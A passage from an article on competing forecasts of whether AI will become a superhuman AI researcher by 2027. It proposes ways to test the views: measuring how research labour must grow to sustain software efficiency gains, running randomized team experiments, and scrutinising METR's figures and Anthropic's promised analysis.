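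Mowshowitz thinks some of his peers are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50 per cent, and argues that anyone surprised by METR's report had not been listening to the companies. Naam looked at the same report and did not change his view. He and the AI Futures group now make very different predictions about 2027.

### Measurements that would separate the views

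The most direct test would be to repeat the Moore's law calculation for AI. A company would need to track how often its software efficiency doubles and how often its total research labour, human and artificial, has to double to keep that pace steady. If efficiency doubled twice in a year while labour doubled once, r would be about 2. If labour had to double four times, r would be about 0.5. The calculation would have to allow for growth in computing power and for the ideas Anthropic could once borrow from companies ahead of it.

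Measuring labour properly requires experiments rather than polls. A company could randomly assign research tasks to teams with and without its best AI, including tasks that people would rather not attempt without it. It could also give some teams more AI labour but no more computing power for experiments. If their output soon stopped rising, that would support Whitfill and Wu's second version.

Naam's data would be more informative if OpenAI and Google gave each new model the same set of research problems, because changes in task difficulty could then not explain a rising or flat success rate. To check METR's 80 per cent figure, readers would need to see the evidence behind it, or a second group of outsiders would need access to that evidence. McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis within weeks. The most important question is whether it will separate AI's contribution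 from those of experiments, staff and data.
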